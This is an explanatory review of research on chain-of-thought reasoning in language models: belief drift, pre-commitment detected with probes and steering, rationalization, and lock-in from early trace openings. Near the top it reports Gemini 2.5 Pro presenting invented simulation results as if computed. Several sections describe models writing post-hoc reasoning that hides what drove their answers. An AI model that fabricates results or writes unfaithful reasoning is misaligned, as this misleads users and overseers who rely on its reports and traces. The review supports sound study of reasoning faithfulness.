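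A harder version had no formula for the answer, so it required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this without a hint, but it had no way to run a simulation. It wrote as though it had run one and made up the results, and its posteriors were poor. When Filbry and colleagues let the same model run Python, it wrote a working simulation and nearly all of the error disappeared.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open models are well behind the best current models, which may do more of this calculation without tools. The made-up simulation would still be a problem for any predictor that conditions on its own trace and can't distinguish invented figures from computed ones.

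### Why intermediate steps can improve an estimate

In the skin-test example, the direct answer was already exact, so the chains could at best reproduce it. Real predictors give poor direct answers to some questions, and intermediate steps can improve those answers even when each step is a guess.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, traced this to the way training data come in clusters. Articles about France name its capital, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few articles about France describe the climate of its capital. A model trained on them may know both links well and still answer the combined question badly. If $B$ carries all the influence of $A$ on $C$, the model can instead use

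$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A),$$

which needs only pairs that it has often seen together. In the hospital, few texts may discuss this antibiotic together with this course of symptoms, while many discuss how each relates to skin tests.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version of the claim for a chain of variables in which a learner sees only neighboring pairs. The learner is also biased toward the uniform distribution, which gives all outcomes equal probability. It has no data on pairs of distant variables, so its direct answer for them is uniform. For neighbors, it learns a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. Combining the neighbor estimates by averaging over intermediate values gives $\lambda p + (1 - \lambda)u$, where $p$ is the true probability for the distant pair, $u$ is the uniform one and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. This reduces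 the error from $|u - p|$ for the direct answer to $(1 - \lambda)\,|u - p|$.

They then trained small language models on samples from artificial networks of 100 yes-or-no variables. Each sample included only a local group of variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. When asked about these pairs directly, the models gave answers close to the overall frequency of the target variable, as if the other variable carried no information. Their estimates were much more accurate when they generated intermediate variables first and the resulting probabilities were averaged over ten runs. Intermediate variables that the models chose worked almost as well as the ideal ones, but irrelevant variables didn't help. Reasoning also didn't help when the training samples included nearly all the variables.

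In an appendix comparing different numbers of sampled chains, one or two chains did worse than a direct answer, and averages over more than three did better. This is because averaging reduces sampling error. In the skin-test example, sampling adds about $0.12/k$ to the squared error of a mean of $k$ chains, while a direct answer that is off by $b$ has a squared error of $b^2$. If the individual links are accurate, one chain is better only when the direct answer is off by more than 0.34, and ten chains are better when it is off by more than 0.11.

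This also explains how guesses can be useful when none of them adds evidence. A single sampled value of $B$ provides no evidence about the world, but averaging over all its values is a computation that combines two things the network had learned separately. The improvement comes from the averaging, so a system that samples one value and reports what follows from it gets the method's variance without most of its benefit.

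### Voting over chains

Prystawski and colleagues compare their averaging with self-consistency, a prompting method in which a model writes several independent chains of thought and returns the most common answer. This is a rough form of averaging. No chain is conditioned on another, so a different early guess in one chain can change only that chain's vote.

But a vote discards the probabilities. In the skin-test example, if each chain votes for its more probable answer, 60 percent vote yes, which happens to be close to 0.62. Now suppose the drug has a probability of 0.55 after a positive test and 0.05 after a negative one. Then 60 percent of the chains still vote yes, so the majority answer is that the drug was the cause, although its posterior probability is only $0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.35$. If each chain instead drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the share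 of yes votes would tend toward 0.35, and the majority answer would be no, which is the more probable answer.

Majority voting across sampled chains works well for problems with one checkable answer, where most disagreement comes from slips in computation. It works less well for a predictor that must report small risks, because if every chain puts the chance of harm at 5 percent, every chain votes "safe". It also can't correct a bias that the chains share, since they tend to agree.

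### Whether real models meet the conditions

Early tests of the martingale property used very simple tasks. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) showed models 50 results from a biased coin and let them generate more, each conditioned on the ones before. Averaged over many continuations, the frequency of heads shouldn't drift, because a model learns nothing from its own flips. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception, but over 100 flips more models left it. Normally distributed numbers and short clinical texts produced further violations. Falck and colleagues called these shifts introspective hallucinations, since a model changes its prediction on average just by querying itself. They also pointed out that a 1 percent chance of error at each step becomes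 a 63 percent chance of at least one error over 100 steps.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average doesn't prove that the martingale property holds. It also doesn't show that individual runs are sound, because different runs could settle on different answers while the average stayed the same.

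*Latent Coherence* tested whether seven recent models' answers satisfy the law of total probability. Each model gave a direct probability for a statement, a probability for each state of a hidden variable, and a probability for the statement given each state. Each question was asked in a separate call, so no answer could influence another. The weighted sum of the conditional probabilities should equal the direct answer, and for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 the two differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Every model came close on synthetic problems that only required a calculation from stated probabilities, but DeepSeek V4-Pro also made persistent errors on questions that gave every number. The largest gaps came from claims with several linked parts and only verbal descriptions of how reliable the sources were. On these, the average gap near an even chance corresponded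 to about 15 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The test also separated errors that averaging can remove from errors that it can't. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps overall. When the same questions were worded three different ways, GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers should reduce them. Gemini's kept much of their size and direction, so resampling would not remove them. More reasoning didn't go with more coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, so a predictor could flag some of its own unreliable answers by computing them both ways.

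Filbry and colleagues found that coherence depends heavily on whether a model can see its earlier answers. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for violations of basic rules, such as that a film can't be more likely to score at least 95 percent with critics than at least 90 percent. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, the violation rate was above half for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, it fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Conditioning on earlier answers helped here because a model that can read its first answer can adjust the second to match, though this doesn't make either answer accurate. A predictor that keeps nothing between queries can't make this adjustment, so its coherence has to come from training.

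The most direct test of reasoning traces comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They had six models reason about forecasting questions, debates from an online forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the probability that it expressed at each stage. He and colleagues then fitted a line,

$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon,$$

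where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability before a step of reasoning, $\Delta b$ is the change during the step and $\varepsilon$ is the leftover error. The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive score means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 setups that used chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the forum debates. At 0.103, two claims that start at 0.2 and 0.8 move 0.06 further apart with each step. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only slightly.

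Errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If it rates an early probability too high by chance, its next rating will probably be lower, which lowers the score. Forecasts were less accurate in setups with scores further from zero. Setups with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than the 0.25 that comes from always saying 0.5, and those with a score around 0.04 did worse than that. This correlation across setups doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors, but it is hard to reconcile with the more innocent explanation that the models start too cautiously and become more confident through useful computation, which should improve accuracy.

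He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained with reinforcement learning to reason, which are now the most common kind. The only such model they tested, DeepSeek R1, had a positive score in all nine of its chain-of-thought setups.

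## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

A positive Martingale Score can arise in two ways. The early sentences of a trace may push the later ones further in the same direction. Or the answer may already be fixed inside the network before the trace begins, and the trace only moves toward it. This second case is called pre-commitment.

In the hospital example, pre-commitment would mean that the model's answer was settled on the antibiotic as soon as it had read the notes. Dismissing the virus in the fifth sentence would then have done no harm, because the figure would have been 90 percent anyway. The error would have come from the run of the network that read the notes, so a predictor that stopped after that run would make it too.

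Full pre-commitment means that $P(y \mid x, z)$ is close to 0 for every trace $z$ the system might write, or close to 1 for every trace. In the skin-test example it was 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the draw. A network can also fall between these cases, with only a leaning toward an answer at the start, which it gives up if the trace goes another way. Most experiments that report pre-commitment have found leanings, some of them very strong.

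Two studies from 2023 introduced the basic tests. Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased models with cues in the prompt and found that the models' explanations did not mention the cues. Tamera Lanham and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had not relied on that reasoning.

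### What probes and steering can show

Later researchers examined the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces while processing a token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights chosen so that the sum is high when the model goes on to answer yes and low when it goes on to answer no. If a probe that uses only the activations just before the trace can predict the model's answers to new questions, those activations contain information about the answer.

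The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUC doesn't show that the answer is fixed in advance. Suppose a system gives yes a probability of 0.95 in half of its cases and 0.05 in the other half. In every case it samples a test result, writes it down and answers accordingly, so the trace settles the answer. A probe that only distinguishes the two kinds of case still has an AUC of 0.95. By the law of total probability, a coherent system that gives yes a probability of 0.95 when asked directly must end 95 percent of its traces in yes, so its starting state must predict where they end.

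Prediction can be even easier when the software always picks the most probable token. The prompt then determines both the trace and the answer, so a good enough probe could predict the answer correctly every time, even if the answer depended on every word of the trace.

Activation steering tests whether a direction in the model's activations causally affects its answer. The researcher subtracts the average activations for "no" answers from the average for "yes" answers, adds a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs, and counts how many answers change. If adding equally large vectors in random directions changes fewer answers, the direction has some specific influence on the answer. But steering may change the reasoning trace, which then changes the answer, so a changed answer doesn't show that the trace had no effect.

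### Yes-or-no questions

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used both methods on five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. None had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a short list of premises. For each task, the researchers fitted the probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500.

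They also altered the traces for 50 correctly answered questions per model and task. In one test, they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits so that the trace implied the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Probe AUC before the trace | Answers changed by deleting the trace | Answers changed by a wrong trace |
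|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to +12 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −1 to +3 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +7 to +11 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to +24 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes worked best on social acceptability and anachronisms, where reasoning added little on average, and worst on logical deduction. These results are consistent with a single run recognizing an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, more easily than it puts three books in order.

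The anachronism results matter most for self-conditioning. The probes were almost perfect and deleting the trace changed few answers, yet a wrong trace overturned more than half of the answers in every model. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed before the trace but "held defeasibly". A model in this state usually writes a trace that agrees with the answer it already leans towards, so the trace appears to have no effect, but a bad trace sampled by chance could still change the answer.

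The deletion test is also weaker evidence than it seems. An unchanged answer shows that the model could do without the trace, but the trace may still have influenced the answer when it was there. Because the researchers tested only questions that the models had answered correctly, a second attempt by another route would often have given the same answer.

One model's results suggest that the probe detects something other than a finished answer. Gemma 2 9B got 65 percent of the logic questions right without reasoning and 90 percent right with it, so its direct and reasoned answers could have agreed on at most 76 percent of questions. The probe's AUC of 0.88 corresponds to an accuracy of about 80 percent if its scores follow two equally wide bell curves. On that assumption, the probe predicted the reasoned answers better than the model's direct answers did. The probe may have detected features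 of the question that the model could use only by reasoning, although the direct prompt was also harder because its worked examples contained no reasoning.

Steering toward the opposite answer changed more answers than random pushes of the same size did. But the random pushes often changed close to half, as if the model had been reduced to guessing. GPT-5-mini classified the traces that ended in a wrong answer after steering. In a sample of 200 that the researchers used to check its consistency, it classified 47 as reaching the new answer validly from a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. It classified another 40 as having true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow. In one of these, the model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected that same statement. Another 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks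 more like damage than like reasoning toward a fixed answer.

Cox and colleagues argue that the traces with true premises suggest the early activations can influence the answer without going through the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that the push may simply have made the word "no" more probable at the end, because they applied it at every token the model wrote, including the answer.

The researchers repeated the experiment on one model trained with reinforcement learning to reason, GPT-OSS-20B. The probes were considerably weaker except on anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect even on anachronisms. The researchers suggest that this kind of training makes the answer depend more on the trace, though their steering method may simply not have suited the model.

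### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a user's request and a list of software tools, and had the models decide whether to call one. Before the first reasoning token, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the other. GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers Cox and colleagues had mostly found hard to predict, also showed a strong early signal on this task, so early predictability seems to depend on the kind of decision as well as the kind of model.

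Still, the apparent decision sometimes changed during the reasoning, with probe readings at the start and end agreeing in just over 80 percent of cases. The probes also became less accurate about 5 percent of the way into the trace, then recovered. The decision may have become unsettled at that point, or the model's activations may have mostly encoded the sentence it was writing.

For the steering test, the researchers used 100 held-out examples for each model, benchmark and direction. The strongest push changed between 11 and 79 percent of decisions when the models reasoned first (the paper's abstract gives a range of 7 to 79 percent). A push taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. Qwen3-4B could also answer without reasoning, which allows a useful comparison:

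| Push on Qwen3-4B | Decisions changed with reasoning | Decisions changed without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Toward a tool call, When2Call benchmark | 62% | 29% |
| Away from a tool call, When2Call benchmark | 49% | 18% |
| Toward a tool call, BFCL benchmark | 53% | 27% |
| Away from a tool call, BFCL benchmark | 26% | 20% |

Reasoning made the decision much easier to change, which we would not expect if the decision were fixed in advance and the trace merely accompanied it. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so a longer text gave the push more chances to act. Some of the push's effect probably passed through the trace.

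The traces often contained reasons for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the user might want the song, that the available function was for volume, and that the correct action was therefore to set the volume to 100.

Two other models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered traces into categories. On When2Call, they agreed about 58 of the cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They judged that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes in 53 of these traces, and that in the other five it had mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds. When steering instead turned the models away from a tool call, both judges classified 18 of 27 changed decisions by Qwen3-4B as drawn-out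 hesitation, and 24 of 39 by GLM-Z1-9B on the other benchmark as wavering between two actions.

Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret the invented reasons as rationalization, meaning reasoning written to support an answer it did not produce. This is plausible because the request had not changed. But the push was still active while the model wrote those reasons, and it may have led to the tool call through the invented wish to hear music at full volume. To show that the decision came first, researchers would need to end the push before the trace began, then test whether replacing the trace undid the push's effect.

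### Hints in the prompt

Researchers can plant a hint in a question so that they know what caused the model's answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favored one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a label hidden in the formatting. If the model switched to the suggested option, they called its reasoning motivated. They then excluded traces that mentioned the hint.

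Their probes, applied before the trace, predicted whether the hint would change the answer with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, averaged over hint types or question sets. The probes could detect nonlinear patterns, so the scores aren't modest just because the probes were limited to weighted sums. In a narrower test, separating models that followed the hint from models that would have chosen the same option anyway, these probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the entire trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better.

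The researchers also tried to recover the hinted option from the activations. For Qwen3-8B, with an expert's opinion as the hint and questions from the MMLU benchmark, a probe on one middle layer was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the trace. In the middle of the trace, its accuracy fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and near the end it returned to 95 percent. The drop might suggest that the model did not settle on the hinted option and hold it throughout. The hint was still in the prompt, so the model could still use it when it answered.

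Probes could also recover the hinted option when the model had rejected it, so finding an answer in the activations doesn't show that the model is going to give it. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering, and they leave open whether the features their probes used cause motivated reasoning.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure that occurs without any hint, in an openly available model. The reasoning is often sound as far as it goes, but the model has already settled on an answer and doesn't use the reasoning. This is closer to what could happen in the hospital, where nobody has planted a diagnosis in the notes.

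### The strength of the first belief

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treated the starting point as a matter of degree. They took the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options without reasoning as its initial belief, and measured the strength of that belief by the normalized entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A_i \mid x) \ln P(A_i \mid x),$$

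where $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are the options. $H$ is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if they share it equally. For a yes-or-no question, an answer of 0.62 gives $H = 0.96$, a very weak belief, and an answer of 0.95 gives $H = 0.29$.

Their detailed analysis covered Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter traces that focused on the chosen answer and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. These traces were also more likely to support the original answer, and the model seldom corrected wrong answers that it had started with high confidence in. The correlations come from averages over groups of questions with similar entropy, which smooths out much of the variation between individual questions.

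Wan and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, but the traces of a coherent system would also usually agree with a strong initial belief. A positive Martingale Score would be better evidence of bias. Easy questions may also need only a short explanation.

In a more informative experiment, Wan and colleagues gave each model another model's reasoning. They selected cases in which this reasoning supported a different answer from the model's own and contained enough information to justify that answer. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B adopted the other answer in 83 percent of cases when its own belief was weak and 51 percent when it was strong. For OLMo2-7B, the figures were 78 and 50 percent. On questions about social situations, the models adopted the other answer in 57 to 70 percent of cases when their belief was weak and about 40 percent when it was strong.

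The models were therefore harder to sway when their beliefs were strong, but the text still overturned those beliefs in two to three cases out of five. A good reasoner would also be harder to sway, since someone who gives an answer a probability of 0.95 needs evidence that favors the alternative by 19 to 1 just to reach even odds. The experiment can't show whether these models resisted too much, because nobody knows how strong the evidence in each trace was.

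Reasoning helped all three models most on algebra problems, where accuracy rose from 22–29 percent to 34–53 percent. On CommonsenseQA it lowered Mistral-7B's score from 71 to 69 percent but raised OLMo2-7B's from 62 to 77. Mistral-7B had stronger initial beliefs on almost all the question sets, so the benefit seems to depend on the strength of those beliefs as well as on the subject.

### Arithmetic, and copying the last line

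The best evidence against pre-commitment comes from arithmetic. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models solve 200 grade-school word problems step by step, stopping them after each step to ask for the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model was right on 1.5 percent of problems before any reasoning, 2 percent after one step, 14 percent after two, 27 percent after three and 56 percent when allowed to finish. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 1.5 to 49 percent.

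Only 3.5 and 4.1 percent of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step, about four problems for each model, so the correct answers were generally not settled in advance. The test doesn't cover wrong answers, so it would miss a wrong number that was settled at the start and kept. It also requires a complete number, which is much harder to produce early than the single yes or no that a probe predicts in the other studies.

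Garcia also found a flaw in the older method of corrupting traces. Traces in common mathematics benchmarks end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model that reads a finished trace can copy the number from that line without using the steps above it. This can make the last steps seem more important than they are. When Garcia corrupted the last third of such traces, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 97 to 21 percent, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. After Garcia removed the answer line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and corrupting the middle third lowered it most, by about 6 points.

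Because of this format confound, the test measured where the model wrote down its answer rather than where it had worked it out. Garcia followed the procedure of Lanham and colleagues on different models and problems, so the result doesn't overturn their own findings, but it does undermine the inference that a model didn't need its reasoning if its answer stayed the same. Cox and colleagues largely avoided the problem because their edited traces stopped before the answer.

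Models can copy a wrong answer from the last line of a solution even when the steps before it are correct. Qwen 2.5-7B did so every time, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) in 30 percent of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B in 1 percent. Size isn't the only factor, because the newer Qwen3-14B, which is about as large as Phi-4, did so in 48 percent. When the smallest model read its own solutions with the last line altered, it followed that line in 69 percent of cases.

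A model can work out an answer through its steps and then, when it reads them back, rely almost entirely on the sentence that states the answer. This is a simple form of self-conditioning rather than pre-commitment. The sentence's position also mattered in a test with Qwen 2.5-7B, where the model followed a wrong answer in 59 percent of cases when it came at the end of the steps but in only 2 percent when it came in a header before the question. An answer stated early in a trace may have another effect, because the model writes its later steps with that answer already in its context.

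### Which answers come early

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the tasks differ. A single run can often recognize an anachronism, an unacceptable action or the lack of a suitable tool, and the model then leans strongly toward one answer before it writes the trace. Word problems need a chain of intermediate results, and the answer appears only as the model writes those results. Short logical deductions fall in between. A hint can create an early leaning on any subject by putting a candidate answer into the prompt, although Mirtaheri and Belkin found that models followed hints less often in algebra than in commonsense questions.

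A model can also commit to an answer partway through its reasoning. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines this as the point where the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable. It calculates that preference from the probabilities the model assigns to different ways of stating each answer, so it doesn't need a trained probe. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) trains a probe to label each sentence of a trace by whether the model has no guess yet, an intermediate guess or its final one. On this view, the sentences before the final guess may have shaped the answer, and only the later ones have no effect on it.

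The models in the probing, steering and interruption experiments had at most 20 billion parameters. Copying declined with size in some model families, so larger models may also differ in how much their answers are settled before the reasoning is written.

Judging whether an antibiotic caused a rash is probably closer to the recognition tasks than to arithmetic. The drug, the timing and the recovery form a familiar pattern, and a network could lean heavily toward the drug after one run. If that leaning were wrong, a trace would often repeat the error and add reasons for it, but working through the possibility of a viral cause in the trace could still change the answer. For a mathematical conjecture, or a dose that depends on several calculations, the network may not lean strongly toward any answer after the first run, in which case most of the errors would arise in the reasoning steps.

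## Early steps that bind the later ones

A model may start writing with no settled answer and then become committed to one through its own first sentences. In lock-in, the early steps of a trace bind the later ones, so a different start would have led to a different answer. To test for it, researchers keep the question fixed, change only the opening of the trace, let the model write the rest many times, and compare the final answers. In the hospital example, one set of traces would continue from the sentence about timing and another from the sentence about viruses. A fully pre-committed model would give the same answer in both sets.

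Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because software can check the answers. Let $V_0$ be the probability that a model answers question $x$ correctly when it writes the whole trace itself, and let $V(z)$ be the probability when the trace has to begin with the opening $z$. Then

$$V_0 = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, V(z).$$

This holds for any model that samples its text, even an incoherent one, because every trace has some opening. If bad openings lower a model's accuracy on a question below its average, good ones must raise it above that average, and the two effects cancel when each opening is weighted by its probability. Lock-in makes the result of a single trace depend on which first few sentences the model happens to sample, much as the earlier result depended on a single sampled skin test.

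### Continuing from a bad start

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested how models continue from bad openings taken from their own failed attempts. It used questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested QwQ-32B and several smaller models distilled from DeepSeek R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its reasoning. For each model, the researchers picked one wrong trace from each of ten questions that the model sometimes got right. They kept the first 15 percent of each trace and sampled 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started from scratch, although ten openings per model is a small sample. The paper calls this effect the prefix dominance trap.

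In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) gave a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own failed traces. The model's accuracy fell as these openings grew longer. They call this tunnel vision and argue that early tokens commit a model irreversibly to one line of thought.

Some of this decline is inevitable, because an opening that contains the whole failed trace always ends in the wrong answer. Accuracy has to fall from $V_0$ to zero by the end of the trace, so the important result is how early it falls.

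Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They tested a model of the same kind and size as Wen and colleagues' on 131 problems, starting it from openings of both wrong and right traces. They also trained several versions of the model with reinforcement learning. They trained two of these on problems that the original model nearly always solved, starting each attempt from the opening of one of its rare failures. The table gives accuracy in percent when the opening is 30 percent of a trace.

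| Version of the model | Free start | Wrong opening | Right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained on new problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| Trained from wrong openings, with lengths chosen to give even odds | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| Trained from wrong openings, each half of a failed trace | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

After 30 percent of a failed trace, the original model had lost about a quarter of its chance of success. At a steady rate it would have lost 30 percent, so the opening had no outsized effect on this model. The models in *Learning from Peers* lost their chances somewhat faster. Their accuracy fell by nearly 20 points after only 15 percent of the trace, which is a loss of nearly a fifth or more from any starting accuracy.

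Training from wrong openings made the model's accuracy depend less on how its trace began, so accuracy fell less after a wrong opening and rose less after a right one. Training on medium-difficulty problems improved overall accuracy almost as much but made wrong openings more harmful, so a model can become more accurate without getting better at recovering from a wrong start. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

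### How much the first step matters

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for the opening, that the first step has a disproportionate influence on the result. They counted everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, and asked a distilled 7-billion-parameter model to answer from that step alone. When this early answer was wrong, the model's accuracy after the full trace was 40 percent lower on average. This is only a correlation. A hard question, or a wrong answer that the model had reached before it wrote anything, would make both answers wrong even if the first step had no effect.

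In a second experiment, they changed the opening themselves. They took the model's correct final explanation, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and started a new trace with the rest, followed by "Alternatively". In one version, they also changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 94.8 to 28.5 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4 to 37.0 percent.

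The change caused these drops, but the altered text was a nearly complete solution with a wrong number in it, rather than a typical first step. The model may simply have copied the number, as Garcia's models copied a wrong last line. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens after the altered opening, while the other model wrote about 1,100, which may help explain why Qwen3-8B's drop was smaller.

Liao and colleagues also built a test from more natural mistakes. They collected first steps that the 7-billion-parameter model had written for competition problems and kept only those from which neither it nor a 14-billion-parameter relative reached the right answer, which left 53 problems. When eight open models had to continue from these steps, seven lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none. These losses are small given that the researchers selected mistakes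 that were hard to recover from. However, most of the models were continuing from another model's first step, which may have influenced them less than one of their own would have.

Size alone doesn't account for the differences. Other developers had further trained a distilled 32-billion-parameter model into two new models. Both were much better than the original at solving the problems when they could choose their own first step, but they lost 9.4 and 9.5 points after a bad first step, compared with 3.7 for the original.

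This kind of test works properly only on models that researchers run themselves. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't let users write the start of the hidden reasoning, so a bad opening has to go into the user's message, where the model may treat it as part of the question. Liao and colleagues tried this with three closed models and warn that the results aren't comparable. As a result, little is known about lock-in among the most capable systems.

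### Several openings instead of one

If a trace is limited by its single opening, a model can write several traces. Wen and colleagues found that longer traces soon stopped helping their small model, while a majority vote over up to 64 separate traces reached a far higher accuracy. They then trained models to write eight separate traces and combine them in one answer, which raised average accuracy by 12.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 7.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Most of this gain came from having several openings, since majority voting came within 4.3 and 2.0 points of the trained method.

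*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* had traces exchange short summaries while reasoning. With this exchange, a bad opening lowered the distilled 14-billion-parameter model's score by 7.81 points instead of 19.88. Traces gained more from summaries that differed from their own. The exchange also removes the independence that makes averaging useful, since a persuasive mistake in one trace can spread to the others.

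### Recovering within a trace

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "alternatively" and then try something else. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often traces with at least one detected failure still ended in a correct answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as instruction-tuned models, but on one of these tasks, a set of visual puzzles, they recovered in only 23 percent of cases. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark that the paper classifies as pattern matching, the instruction-tuned models recovered more often, in 24.5 percent of cases. When no failure was detected, both kinds of model were right 96 to 99 percent of the time.

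Models also recover less often from wrong answers that have lasted longer. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) stopped traces at intervals, asked for the current answer, and let the model write another 256 tokens. When the wrong answer matched all the recent answers, Qwen3 corrected it in 10 percent of continuations and a DeepSeek model in 5 percent. When it matched fewer than half of them, the rates were 31 and 28 percent. Stable wrong answers may be more common on harder questions, so these figures don't prove that stability itself prevents recovery. They also cover only short continuations.

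In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), models that rewrote the end of a flawed trace typically continued along a similar wrong line, sometimes to a different wrong answer. The paper's example kept the first 75 percent of the trace, which already contained most of the reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead restarted from the last valid step before the error. Some failed traces could still reach the correct answer from there, which suggests that an unlucky draw at the next step had caused the failure. The paper uses a generous standard, counting a trace as recoverable if even one new continuation succeeds, but the result still shows that a trace's first tokens do not always determine whether it reaches the correct answer.

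Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, looked for the point where recovery becomes unlikely. They cut failed traces by Qwen3-4B at ten evenly spaced places and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the traces they plot, the success rate is high after early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Part of the drop may come from their token limit, which also covered the text they kept, so later cuts left the model less room to finish.

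They then tried to steer the model away from its mistake by adding a few words at the cut. Adding "wait", "hmm", "turtle" or an instruction to try another way barely changed the success rate. When they closed the model's turn and sent the same words as a new message from the user, the success rate rose substantially. They built a correction method on this finding, using a small network to choose where to cut. Across four models and six sets of mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy from 37.1 to 55.3 percent. The message they used, "Resolve this concisely", may also have helped by producing solutions that fit within the limit.

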